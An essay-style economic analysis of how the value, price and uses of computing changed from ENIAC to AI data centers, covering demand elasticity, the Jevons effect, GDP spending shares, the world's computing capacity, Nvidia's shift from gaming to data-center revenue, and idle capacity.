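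Price declines also may not reflect the value of new capabilities. Greenstein gives the examples of databases that answer queries immediately and systems that many people can use without interruption. In his model, larger mainframes made up 25% of systems in 1981 but provided 54% of buyers' surplus. Yet if all systems up to four years old had disappeared, the model estimates that buyers would have lost no more than about 4% of their surplus in any year, because they could have used slightly older machines. Greenstein thinks the true loss would have been greater, since the model leaves out many improvements. He also expects that buyers would have lost an enormous amount by 1981 if all progress had stopped in 1968.

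Demand curves are of little use for services that cost nothing. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Wellbeing*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni instead asked people how much money they would accept to give up a digital service. The think tank ITIF's *How Digital Services Boost Consumer Welfare* (2023) lists 2017 values including $8,414 a year for email and $168 for free music services. It cautions that only about 500 people answered at each price, which may have inflated or skewed the results. A later study asked over 39,000 Facebook users in 13 countries about ten digital goods and found gains in the trillions, according to ITIF's *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations by Trillions* (2023). *The Attention Economy* infers the value of free services from the time people spend on them.

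These figures are much larger than the estimates for PCs, partly because they measure how much money people would want in return for giving something up. Unlike the amount people can pay, that amount isn't limited by how much they have. The value of email also depends on software, networks and its other users, so no one can say how much of the $8,414 is due to computation. Still, the surveys confirm that a service can be worth a lot to people even when one more use of it is worth almost nothing.

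### Which way the causation runs

Chips became cheaper because manufacturers learned to make computation at lower cost, not because people wanted chips less. If demand had collapsed, both the price and the quantity would have fallen, but the computing power available per hour of work rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005. As the price fell, it became sensible to use computers for things that had not been worth the cost before.

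Demand also grew, partly because hardware got cheaper. Greenstein describes a cycle in which mainframe owners added software and equipment until the processor became a bottleneck, bought a bigger one, and then added more software. Growing demand tends to hold prices up. Coyle and Hampton suggest, for example, that AI users raised the price of some recent processors. The price of computing still fell because production improved even faster than demand grew.

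If computing became expensive again, its marginal value would rise. Suppose the price in the invented market from the first section goes from 10 cents back to $10. People stop using computers for games and writing, but the payroll offices keep using them, and the marginal value is $10 again. Users lose $500 in benefits and spend only $22 less. Anyone who judged people's need for computers by the 10-cent price would badly underestimate the harm.

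For the same reason, a falling price is not evidence that people are running out of uses for computing. Suppose the price falls a hundredfold in two markets. In the first, buyers purchase a thousand times as many operations as before and spend ten times as much. In the second, they purchase only twice as many and spend a fiftieth as much. The last operation bought is worth a hundredth of its former value in both markets, but only buyers in the second seem close to having all the computing they want.

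## Whether computing as a whole became more valuable

Spending on computing rose while the value of an operation collapsed, but it rose far less than the number of operations. Between about 1950 and 2005, Americans' computing power grew roughly two trillion times, and their spending on it grew perhaps 60 times after inflation. This puts the value exponent β at about 0.15, so spending rose by about 11% each time computing power doubled.

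### What buyers spent

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series records what US businesses spend on computers and related equipment. The table compares this spending with GDP and with the bureau's official price index, *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, which adjusts for quality.

| Year | Spending on computers | Share of US GDP | Price index (2017 = 100) |
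|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.2 billion | 0.04% | 639,115 |
| 1970 | $2.7 billion | 0.25% | 60,098 |
| 1980 | $12.5 billion | 0.44% | 8,403 |
| 1990 | $38.6 billion | 0.65% | 2,222 |
| 2000 | $103.2 billion | 1.0% | 317 |
| 2010 | $99.6 billion | 0.66% | 108 |
| 2017 | $105.8 billion | 0.54% | 100 |
| 2025 | $270.7 billion | 0.9% | 104 |

Until 2000, spending on computers grew much faster than the economy. Between 2000 and 2017 their price fell by two thirds, but spending hardly rose, so computers' share of GDP halved. Spending then grew rapidly again as companies built data centers for AI. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $406 billion a year, or about 1.3% of GDP, a larger share than at the peak of the dot-com boom.

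These figures leave out households, governments and software. The stock of private software grew from $264 billion in 2000 to $1.22 trillion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Software*. That was 1.3% of all US fixed assets, which the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025) value at $91.5 trillion.

Spending on a wider category, which also includes communications equipment, shows no lasting decline as a share of GDP. Businesses spent $1.7 billion on it in 1947 (about 0.7% of GDP), $451 billion in 2000 (about 4.4%) and $1,381 billion in 2025 (about 4.5%), according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. The 2000 figure comes from DBnomics' copy of the series.

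Measures of the capital stock show a similar pattern. Nordhaus puts computing's share of US capital at 0.1% in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. In 1900, the share was about a twentieth of its 1945 level. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* found in July 2026 that information equipment's share of all business equipment had only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s, but that the share of software and research in business capital had kept rising.

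Computers lose value quickly, so their share of the capital stock understates how much they have to earn each year. Eden and Gaggl (2017) estimate those earnings in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, using a version of the user cost. By their estimate, information and communication technology earned 0.63% of US income in 1950, 1.2% in 1967 and 4.1% in 2013. Total earnings rose because the stock of equipment and software grew faster than the yearly earnings of each unit fell.

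### Estimating β from the history

If spending follows a power of the quantity of computing, then

β = ln(growth in spending) / ln(growth in quantity)

where each growth figure is a multiple of the starting level. Nordhaus's estimates of computing power per hour of work, which rose from about one clerk around 1950 to about a trillion in 2005, give the growth in quantity. The number of hours Americans worked roughly doubled between 1950 and 2005, so the total quantity of computing grew about two trillion times.

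Nordhaus's median price of computing fell by a factor of about 190 billion, from $25.70 per million units in the 1940s to $0.00000000014 in 2000–2006. The quantity of computing grew by a factor of two trillion, so spending grew by a factor of about 11 (two trillion divided by 190 billion). β is therefore ln(11) / ln(2 × 10¹²), or about 0.08.

However, the starting price is from around 1945 and the starting quantity is from around 1950, and computing got a lot cheaper in between. Taking the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the median prices for the 1940s and 1950s gives a 1950 price of about $4.40. With that starting price, spending grew by a factor of about 62 and β is 0.15.

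Another estimate uses the share of the capital stock made up of computers, software and office equipment, which rose 23-fold between 1945 and 2000. Real GDP grew nearly sixfold in that time. If the whole capital stock grew in line with GDP, the real value of those goods rose about 130-fold. Dividing that value by the price of an operation gives the quantity. For the price in 2000, the table uses a figure between Nordhaus's medians for the 1990s and 2000–2006.

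| | From computing power per hour worked | From the capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About 1950 to 2005 | 1945 to 2000 |
| Starting price per million units | $4.40 | $25.70 |
| Final price per million units | $0.00000000014 | $0.0000000009 |
| Fall in price | 32 billion times | 29 billion times |
| Growth in spending or value | 62 times | 130 times |
| Growth in quantity | 2.0 trillion times | 3.7 trillion times |
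| β | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both methods use Nordhaus's prices, so they are not fully independent, but one starts from counts of machines and the other from the national accounts. Their estimates of quantity differ by less than a factor of two, which is reassuring. The dollar amounts are also plausible. At the 2000–2006 price, a trillion clerks' worth of computing cost about 49 cents per hour worked, or roughly $120 billion a year for the whole country, and businesses alone spent $84 billion on computers in 2005.

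The result does not depend much on the exact inputs. Software probably made up about half of the capital that Nordhaus counts for 2000, and leaving it out lowers the second estimate from 0.17 to 0.15. If the figure for growth in spending were wrong by a factor of ten, the first estimate would change by only 0.08. For β to reach one half, spending would have had to grow by a factor of 1.4 million instead of 62.

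The choice of price index matters more. Spending on computers rose about tenfold after inflation between 1970 and 2000. With the official index, the quantity of computers rose about 7,000-fold, which gives a β of 0.27. With Nordhaus's prices, the number of operations bought rose about 50-million-fold, which gives a β of 0.13. Nordhaus's prices are for raw computing power, so 0.13 is the better comparison for AI compute measured in FLOP. It is also a little below Shulman's rough estimate of one-fifth.

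The official index allows a comparison between decades. After inflation, β was about 0.25 in the 1970s, 0.29 in the 1980s and 0.27 in the 1990s. It was negative between 2000 and 2017, when businesses bought about three times as many computers, adjusted for quality, but spent about a quarter less on them in real terms. Some of the money probably went to software and services instead.

Nobody could have made this calculation from the official accounts before December 1985, because the accounts had assumed for more than two decades that computer prices never changed (Gordon 1990, *Computer Processors and Peripherals*). Under that assumption, quantity grows exactly as fast as spending, so β is always 1.

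### Why β does not measure the effect of cheaper computing

The size of the market, A in the demand formula from the first section, also grew between 1950 and 2005. The calculation above attributes all of the growth in quantity to the fall in price, so it probably overstates the effect of price.

If A grew only as fast as real GDP, which grew by a factor of about 6.5 between 1950 and 2005, then lower prices account for the remaining growth in quantity, a factor of about 310 billion. The elasticity is then ln(3.1 × 10¹¹) / ln(3.2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.09, which lowers β from 0.15 to about 0.08. If software, networks and experience with computers raised demand by another factor of ten, the elasticity falls to 1 and β to zero. Spending would then have stayed flat if A had not grown.

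A tenfold increase in demand is easy to believe. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers produced about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The median cost of a computation fell by only a factor of 1.6 between the late nineteenth century and 1900–1939, so most of the growth in production must have come from better designs, growing offices and more people getting used to working with machines.

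New kinds of computers later had a similar effect. Gordon's figures for US purchases, in millions of dollars, show where the growth came from. Mainframes cost more than $250,000, microcomputers cost less than $20,000, and minicomputers cost something in between.

| | 1964 | 1974 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 1,670 | 6,200 | 10,360 |
| Minicomputers | | 577 | 4,185 |
| Microcomputers | | | 7,750 |
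| Total | 1,670 | 6,777 | 22,295 |

Spending on mainframes rose by two thirds between 1974 and 1984, less than general inflation. Almost three quarters of the increase in total spending came from the two smaller types of computer. A forecaster in 1974 who looked only at mainframes might reasonably have concluded that the market was close to saturation.

Cheaper hardware created some of this demand, so removing every increase in A would understate the long-run effect of cheap computing, while leaving them all in overstates it. The historical β is best read as a description of how computing power and spending grew together. It would be a forecast only if incomes, software and new products kept growing alongside computing power as they did in the past.

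### Direct estimates of the elasticity

Since the 1960s, economists have tried to work out how much of the growth in computer purchases was a response to price. Nordhaus dates the economics of computers to Gregory Chow's *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* (1967). Chow estimated the prices of systems from 1955–1965, adjusting for multiplication time, memory size and access time. Demand curves were hard to measure in that decade because companies were adopting a machine that hardly any of them had owned before. By Gordon's figures, purchases rose from $63 million in 1955 to $1.8 billion in 1965.

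*Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing* (Tam, 1996) studied how US organizations responded to mainframe prices over a longer period, 1955–1984. It used a diffusion model, which describes how a new technology spreads from its first users to the rest of the market. Without such a model, a company's decision to buy its first computer after seeing a competitor use one could be mistaken for a response to price if prices fell that year.

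Research on personal computers often measures something narrower than demand for computing as a whole. Stavins's *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* estimated elasticities for individual PC models. They varied between models and over time, and demand was more elastic for new models and for companies new to the market. A high elasticity for one model doesn't mean that demand for computing is elastic. If Dell cuts its price by 10% and sells 40% more PCs, most of the new customers might otherwise have bought a Compaq.

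Estimates of consumer surplus also provide evidence about elasticity. If elasticity is constant, Brynjolfsson's threefold ratio of value to cost, which also appears in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1994), implies a β of one third and an elasticity of 1.5. The true elasticity is probably lower, because a less elastic demand curve could produce the same ratio if nobody would pay more than some maximum price.

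The elasticity of demand for semiconductors depends partly on who is buying. At a workshop reported in *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (National Research Council, 2002), Kenneth Flamm said that government demand was very price-inelastic. An army that needs chips for missiles will buy about the same number at twice the price. Inelastic buyers gain a lot from a price cut but do not buy much more, so they raise consumer surplus and lower β.

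The cloud studies described in the first section found elasticities between about 0.5 and 1.2. The historical growth in quantity and price implies about 1.2, or about 1.1 after using GDP to adjust for a growing market. Brynjolfsson's ratio implies at most 1.5. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't establish whether cheaper computing by itself raises total spending. All of them are far too low to put β close to 1, since even an elasticity of 5, more than three times the highest estimate, would give a β of only 0.8.

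### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. People now call it a "Jevons effect" whenever cheaper or more efficient use of something raises the total amount used. Computing is an obvious example if we count operations, but a rise in operations doesn't necessarily mean a rise in spending.

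Spending is R = P · Q. If the price changes a little and demand does not shift, then

dR/dP = Q + P · (dQ/dP) = Q · (1 − ε)

The right-hand side is negative only when ε is above 1, so a lower price raises spending only in that case. If the elasticity is constant, a thousandfold fall in price multiplies spending by 1,000^(ε − 1), which is about 2.8 if ε is 1.15 and about 0.5 if ε is 0.9.

Jevons asked about fuel, and the condition for fuel use to rise is stricter. Suppose electricity makes up a share s of the cost of an operation, and chips start using 1% less electricity per operation. Each operation then costs s% less, so users run about s · ε% more of them. Total electricity use rises only if s · ε is greater than 1. If electricity is a fifth of the cost, the elasticity ε has to be above 5.

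When the market is also growing, the approximate rule for spending is

growth of spending = growth of A + (ε − 1) × rate of price decline

so higher spending alone is not evidence of a Jevons effect. Between 2017 and 2025, US businesses increased their spending on computers by a factor of 2.6 while the official price index rose by 4%. Taken at face value, the increase was entirely a rise in demand. The index may miss improvements in AI chips, however, and in that case some of the increase was a response to cheaper operations. Between 2000 and 2017 the price did fall, by two thirds, and real spending on computers fell too. More computers and lower spending are what one would expect when ε is below 1, unless demand for the machines was weakening for other reasons.

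### Computers and productivity growth

Growth accounting estimates how much an input adds to economic growth by multiplying its share of income by the growth in its quantity. Gordon asked why US productivity growth outside manufacturing had slowed almost to zero in the 1980s if computers were so productive. Part of the answer is that computers were still a small share of the economy.

A rough calculation with the official figures illustrates this. It uses spending on computers as a share of GDP in place of their share of income, and growth in purchases in place of growth in the stock of computers. Growth rates are logarithmic.

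| Period | Average share of GDP | Yearly growth in quantity | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 0.35% | 35% | 0.12 percentage points |
| 1980–1990 | 0.54% | 25% | 0.13 percentage points |
| 1995–2000 | 0.94% | 33% | 0.31 percentage points |
| 2000–2017 | 0.77% | 7% | 0.05 percentage points |

In the 1970s, the quantity of computers that businesses bought grew by a third each year, but this added only about a tenth of a percentage point to economic growth. In the late 1990s, purchases grew at about the same rate but added more than twice as much, because computers made up a larger share of the economy. The productivity boom that economists usually date to 1995–2004 therefore began when computers were important enough and improving fast enough to affect growth noticeably. After 2000, growth in purchases slowed sharply. The true contribution changed less abruptly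 than the figures in the table, because companies kept using machines they had bought during the boom.

The table covers only hardware in use, but software and communications equipment also contributed, as did productivity gains in chip factories. In Eden and Gaggl's model, which includes software and communications equipment, information technology accounts for about a third of US output growth in recent decades, with an estimated welfare gain of 4%. That gain is close to Greenwood and Kopecky's estimate for PCs and very small compared with the growth in computing power.

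Flamm's estimate for chips is larger. Semiconductor manufacturing was approaching 1% of US GDP around 2000, and by his calculation one year of improvement at the historical rate was worth about 0.16% of GDP in every later year. He put the accumulated gain at about 5% of GDP after 20 years and 20% after 30, although he said the longer calculation required "a lot of brave assumptions". Thirty gains of 0.16% add up to less than 5%, so the yearly gain would have to grow a great deal for the total to reach 20%. For comparison, Flamm cited estimates that the benefit of American railroads to consumers equaled about 4% of output after 30 years of building and more than 10% after 60.

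The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* credits investment in information processing equipment with 0.37 percentage points of US growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024. These figures count equipment purchases as demand, before subtracting imports, whether or not anyone has yet produced anything useful with the equipment.

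## How the uses of computing changed, from weapons research to games

The national accounts record what businesses paid for computers, but not how they used them. Evidence of use in the first four decades comes from individual machines, and an inventory of the world's computing power also covers 1986 to 2007. Buyers arrived roughly in order of how much a calculation was worth to them, starting with armies and weather services and ending with families who wanted to play games. The early users kept using computers, and chips developed for games later became the main hardware for AI.

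### Armies, weather services and offices

ENIAC's additions cost the US Army about $2.70 per million, by the estimate in the first section, but were worth much more. ENIAC took 30 seconds to calculate the path of one shell, which took a person 20 hours. In those 30 seconds it could do 150,000 additions, which cost about 40 cents. If the person earned $1 an hour, which is a guess, ENIAC saved the Army about $20 per path, or $133 per million additions. The true saving was smaller because, as Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* points out, operators had to rewire the machine by hand for even a slightly different calculation. ENIAC's thermonuclear calculation can't be valued this way, because it was too long for people to do by hand.

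Weather forecasters first used ENIAC in 1950, when a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney produced 24-hour forecasts. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so it was finished at around the time it was meant to predict. In 1955 the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy began to issue routine forecasts from an IBM 701, which rented for around $15,000 a month and did about 16,000 additions a second. At 2,000 hours of use a year, a million additions cost $1.56, not much less than on ENIAC. But a forecast that comes too late is worth nothing, so the same additions were worth far more on a machine that could finish in time.

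J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, was the first company to use a computer for office work. It built its own machine, LEO, and started running it in 1951. A few years later LEO was doing the payroll. It worked out an employee's pay in 1.5 seconds, compared with eight minutes for an experienced clerk. If the clerk earned the equivalent of 60 cents an hour, eight minutes of work cost 8 cents. LEO did roughly a thousand operations in 1.5 seconds, so its operations were worth about $80 per million, close to the estimate for ENIAC.

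American companies bought the UNIVAC, which cost more than $1 million in the mid-1950s and did about 1,900 additions a second. Assuming the same 20% user cost and 2,000 hours of use, they paid at least $15 per million additions, over five times as much as the Army had paid. They were paying mainly for the tape drives, because payroll involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing records, which ENIAC did badly.

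Airlines needed computers for their records too. American Airlines and IBM spent about $40 million on SABRE, a reservation system that ran on two IBM 7090 mainframes and handled all of the airline's bookings by 1964. It processed about 83,000 calls a day. Assuming an annual user cost of 20%, the system cost $8 million a year, or about 26 cents a call. Before SABRE, a booking took about 90 minutes on average to process, and clerks could easily sell the same seat twice or leave it empty.

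### Spreadsheets, games, phones and video

The Apple II went on sale in 1977 for $1,298. It could do perhaps 300,000 additions a second, at a user cost of about a hundredth of a cent per million, although it added numbers of less than three digits, compared with ten for ENIAC. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, followed two years later at about $100. A manager could change one sales figure and the program would recalculate the whole table. People had done such tables by hand, but few would have redone one ten times to see what happened if sales were a little lower.

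Atari's 2600 games console, which also came out in 1977, cost $199 and used a cheaper version of the Apple II's processor. The same kind of operation could therefore help plan a company's budget or move a spaceship across a television screen. Many home computers were used for both work and games. The Commodore 64, which cost $595 in 1982, ran spreadsheets and word processors but became famous for its games.

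Digital video and smartphones brought computing to people who had no interest in computers. YouTube opened in 2005, and Apple sold the first iPhone in 2007 for $499. Video needs far more operations than office work. Naik lists roughly how fast a machine has to be for different jobs, in notes that he describes as unvetted:

| Job | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 1 to 100 |
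| Updating a column of a spreadsheet | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Playing music or video | 1 million to 100 million |
| Running many programs at once, with some slowness in demanding games | 1 billion to 100 billion |
| Weather prediction, drug screening | 1 trillion and up |

An hour of video at 10 million operations a second uses a thousand times as many operations as an hour of spreadsheet work at 10,000 a second. If the user valued both hours equally, each video operation would be worth a thousandth as much as each spreadsheet operation.

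### What the Army and a player paid

Sony's PlayStation 2 cost $299 when it reached the United States in 2000, and its main processor ran at 295 million cycles a second. To compare it with ENIAC, the table counts one addition per cycle and applies the same 20% user cost and 2,000 hours a year to both machines.

| | ENIAC | PlayStation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $486,804 | $299 |
| User cost per year | $97,361 | $59.80 |
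| Additions per second | 5,000 | 295 million |
| Additions per year | 36 billion | 2.1 quadrillion |
| Cost per million additions | $2.70 | $0.000000028 |

The price of an addition fell by a factor of about 96 million. Consumer prices rose roughly ninefold between 1946 and 2000, so the factor was closer to 850 million after adjusting for inflation. It would be larger if calculated from the console's top speed of 6.2 billion floating-point operations a second, which is 21 times the rate in the table.

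Almost nobody plays for 2,000 hours a year. Someone who played for two hours a day and threw the console away after five years would have paid about 8 cents an hour, nearly three times as much per addition as in the table. That error is small compared with a factor of 96 million.

It is harder to estimate what an addition was worth to the player. A movie ticket cost a little over $5 in 2000, or about $2.50 an hour. If an hour of play was worth that much, the console's additions were worth $0.0000024 per million, more than 50 million times less than the $133 for ENIAC's firing tables. Even this figure is too high, because it attributes all of the game's value to the hardware and none to the people who designed the game. Both buyers still got much more value than they paid for, about 49 times the user cost for the Army and 30 times the hourly cost for the player.

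### An inventory of the world's computers

Individual machines don't show how much of the world's computing went to each use. The best evidence on that is Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. For each type of device they multiplied the number in the world by its performance, and then added up the results:

capacity = sum over all types of (number of devices × instructions per second per device)

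The stock in any year included machines from many earlier years, so the estimates of computing capacity use a separate speed for machines from each year. The whole project, which also covered storage and communication, drew on 1,120 sources and used interpolation where data were missing. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by ...*, describes the result as capacity "as if all computers ran all the time".

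The inventory has two groups of computers. General-purpose machines, such as PCs, servers, consoles, phones and pocket calculators, run what their users choose. Application-specific chips do one kind of job inside another device. They include the microcontroller in a microwave oven, the signal processor in a CD player and the graphics chip that draws the picture on a monitor.

Pocket calculators held 41% of general-purpose computing capacity in 1986. By 2000, personal computers held 86%. By 2007, their share had fallen to 66%, while game consoles had 25% and servers and mainframes only 3%, according to *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012). The large share for calculators is a little misleading, since most of them sat unused most of the time. When Hilbert and López adjusted for the time people spent using each device,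 servers and mainframes made up 89% of the total in 1986.

Naik gives supercomputers 0.03% of installed capacity in 2007 and pocket calculators 0.3%, but these figures are almost certainly swapped. Supercomputers provided 4% of the capacity in use that year, and people used at least 5.8% of installed capacity. If supercomputers had only 0.03% of installed capacity, they could have provided only about 0.5% of the capacity in use, even running nonstop. A share of 0.3% is consistent with their 4% share of use, and means consoles had about 80 times as much computing power as supercomputers.

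The shares hide how much everything grew. The next table converts them into millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| | 1986 | 2007 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose computers | 300 million | 6.4 trillion | 21,000 times |
| Pocket calculators | 120 million | 1.9 billion | 16 times |
| Supercomputers | Under 1.5 million | 19 billion | Over 10,000 times |
| Application-specific chips in the sample | 430 million | 190 trillion | 440,000 times |
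| Graphics chips | Under 43 million | 184 trillion | Over 4 million times |

General-purpose computers' share of all computing capacity fell from 41% to 3% because the capacity of graphics chips grew so much faster. By 2007, graphics chips had about 94% of the computing power in the inventory. Most of the world's computing capacity was either drawing pictures on screens or idle.

The 94% figure is rough, because the speed of a specialized chip is often hard to express in MIPS. Hilbert and López call specialized chips the least complete part of their inventory. They counted only three kinds because they mainly wanted to show that such chips had overtaken general-purpose computers. Counting more kinds would lower the share of graphics chips, but also that of general-purpose computers. They also trust their computing figures less than those for storage and communication, because there is no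 generally accepted measure of a computer's performance.

Nearly all of the growth came from faster machines. Hilbert finds that the number of general-purpose computers grew by 8% a year and their average performance by 49%. Over 21 years, the number of machines rose about fivefold and their average performance more than 4,000-fold. A household that replaced its computer every few years therefore got thousands of times more computing power without deciding it needed that much.

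### Estimates since 2007

There doesn't seem to be a later inventory of the same kind. Hilbert's website lists updates from 2014 and 2017, but they cover storage and telecommunications. Naik extended the trend to 2014 and guessed that all the world's computers could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations a second at full capacity.

The research group AI Impacts (2016) considers this estimate far too high. The cheapest hardware it knew of cost about $1 a year for each billion operations per second, so even 10²² operations per second would cost $10 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output. Its own estimate for the end of 2015 is between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second.

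DeLong guesses about 10²² operations a second for 2026. His figures for 1986 and 2006 are dozens of times lower than those in the inventory he cites, so this guess could easily be off by a similar factor. None of these later estimates is broken down by use, as Hilbert and López's was. The only shares that compare consoles, phones and supercomputers on one scale are therefore almost twenty years old, and they predate the smartphone boom and modern AI.

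### Science kept growing, and so did games

Computers did much more serious work in 2007 than in 1986, even though it made up a smaller share of computing. The world's supercomputers had about 60 times as much capacity in 2007 as all general-purpose computers had in 1986. People used them for much the same work as ENIAC, including weapons research and weather forecasting, but with far more computation for each problem.

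Scientists could also afford to work on problems that nobody would have attempted before. In November 2013, the company Cycle Computing rented enough of Amazon's cloud to search through 205,000 chemical compounds in 18 hours, for $33,000. Naik gives the system's top speed as 1.1 quadrillion operations a second. At that speed, it could do 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 18 hours, which would have taken ENIAC around 450 million years. The price was less than a twentieth of a cent per trillion operations.

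In 2000, a PlayStation 2 running at top speed cost its owner about three times as much per operation as the chemists paid. The chemists paid less because they bought later, and the greater importance of their work did not affect the price.

Mass-market buyers, including people who bought PCs to play games, helped pay for the chips that scientists used for work such as weather forecasting. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which sales finance better processors, which then attract more buyers. The market grew from a few military and space projects to more than two billion PCs, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about a decade, more than any weapons laboratory could have spent on processors.

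Sometimes the laboratories bought the game hardware itself. According to Hilbert and López, researchers occasionally used clusters of game consoles in place of a supercomputer. In 2008, Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, started running Roadrunner, a supercomputer that combined ordinary processors with a version of the PlayStation 3's main chip. According to National Geographic, it was the first hybrid machine of this kind, and a few dozen others followed with graphics chips. In 2010, China's National University of Defense Technology announced the world's fastest computer. It was built with chips from Nvidia, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *How Videogames Are Changing the Economy* (2011), had sold hundreds of millions of graphics chips for video games.

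Entertainment also has value of its own. Sony sold more than 150 million PlayStation 2 consoles. Even at an average price of $150, buyers would have paid over $22 billion, thousands of times what the Army paid for ENIAC, adjusted for inflation. They could have spent the money on something else, so they presumably expected enjoyment worth at least that much. Economists have no reason to leave that enjoyment out when they add up what computers are worth, even if an hour of play may seem less important than a firing table.

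### How game chips came to run AI

A graphics chip has to calculate the color of millions of pixels many times a second. The pixels hardly depend on each other, so the chip can work on many at once. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, a typical graphics chip runs at about a third of the clock speed of a typical ordinary processor but does around 100 times as many calculations in each cycle, or about 33 times as many per second. Graphics chips are poorly suited to programs in which each step depends on the one before.

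Neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, happen to suit graphics chips well. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics chip can do thousands of these multiplications at once. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to the same approach. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a graphics chip ran AlexNet at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

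The training run used both cards for six days, which cost about $10 if their user cost was 60% of their price per year, in line with the estimates for PCs in the 1990s. It is hard to think of a more valuable use of $10 worth of gaming hardware, although most of the credit belongs to the researchers and the people who had labeled the photographs.

AI researchers could not have paid for such a chip themselves. In 2018 it cost about $80 million to bring a specialized chip to market with the latest manufacturing technology. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialized processors a maker would have to sell before they beat ordinary ones that keep improving. When ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, even a chip 100 times as fast needed a market of about 83,000 units, and one twice as fast needed a million. At the 8% yearly improvement of 2008–2013, the numbers fall to 15,000 and 81,000.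 Few people were training neural networks before 2012, but gamers had already bought enough graphics chips to cover the cost of developing them.

Nvidia later designed chips specifically for data centers and charged much more for them. Its RTX 4090 gaming card and its H100 data-center chip both came out in 2022. The gaming card can do about 165 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI systems often use. It sold for $1,599, so it cost about $10 per trillion operations a second. The H100 can do about 990 trillion and typically sold for around $30,000, or about $30 per trillion. Part of the difference pays for more and faster memory and for connections that let thousands of chips work together. Still, AI companies were willing to pay three times as much as gamers for the same amount of arithmetic, and they bought enormous quantities.

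Nvidia's accounts show how quickly the business changed. Its financial years end in late January.

| Year ending in January | Gaming revenue | Data-center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2020 | $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion |
| 2026 | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion |

Nvidia's data-center revenue passed its gaming revenue in the early 2020s and was 12 times as large in the year to January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Data-center revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips, and networking brought in $14.8 billion of the $75.2 billion total in the quarter to April 2026. The total rose to $89.0 billion in the quarter to July and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that everything else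 Nvidia sells brought in about $8.2 billion in the October quarter, or 7% of its revenue.

Nvidia's gaming revenue also grew almost sixfold in the ten years to January 2026, when it reached the highest annual level the company had ever reported. Like scientific computing in 2007, gaming is now a larger business than ever but a much smaller share of the total.

In May 2026 Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately. It now combines sales for PCs and consoles with those for workstations, robots and cars. In the first quarter reported this way, the combined revenue grew 29% from a year earlier, but Nvidia said, according to Wccftech, that high prices for memory and complete systems had slowed demand for consumer PCs. AI data centers also need huge amounts of memory, so players are probably paying more for their computers because of AI.

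## How much computing capacity sits idle

The previous section's figures for the world's computing power are calculated as if every machine ran at full speed all day. People use a personal computer for a few hours a day and use little of its processing power even then, so well over 90% of its capacity goes unused. Chips in AI data centers are busier, but they still deliver much less than they could. Owners of idle PCs have found almost no buyers for their spare capacity, while the owner of one partly idle group of AI data centers has signed contracts to rent it out for about $26 billion a year.

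### Installed and effective capacity

Installed capacity is what hardware could do if it ran all the time, and effective capacity is what it actually does. Hilbert and López estimate the second from the first and from surveys of how long people use each device:

effective capacity = installed capacity × hours of use per day / 24

By this measure, people used between 6% and 9% of the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers over the two decades to 2007. Naik gives this as a figure for PCs, but it also covers servers, game consoles and phones. Hilbert and López estimate that company servers were in use a third of the time. That estimate, combined with each device's share of capacity before and after the adjustment, implies that people used PCs and consoles for roughly 1.7 hours a day.

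Hilbert and López call this the "gross" effective capacity because it counts a PC as fully used whenever someone is sitting in front of it, even if they are only reading. A "net" figure would count only the work the processor does, but they had no such data for most devices. They could compare the two for internet connections. In 2007, people reported being online for 1.6 hours a day, but traffic on the main networks was equivalent to only nine minutes a day at full speed.

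In *Dependability Mechanisms for Desktop Grids*, Domingues (2008) measured processor use directly on 169 PCs in 11 computer classrooms for 77 days. The processors were idle 97.9% of the time on average, rising to 99.7% when nobody was using the machine and falling to 94.2% when somebody was. These averages imply that the PCs had a user for about 33% of the recorded time. The gross measure would have counted all of that time as use, giving a figure sixteen times the true one of 2%.

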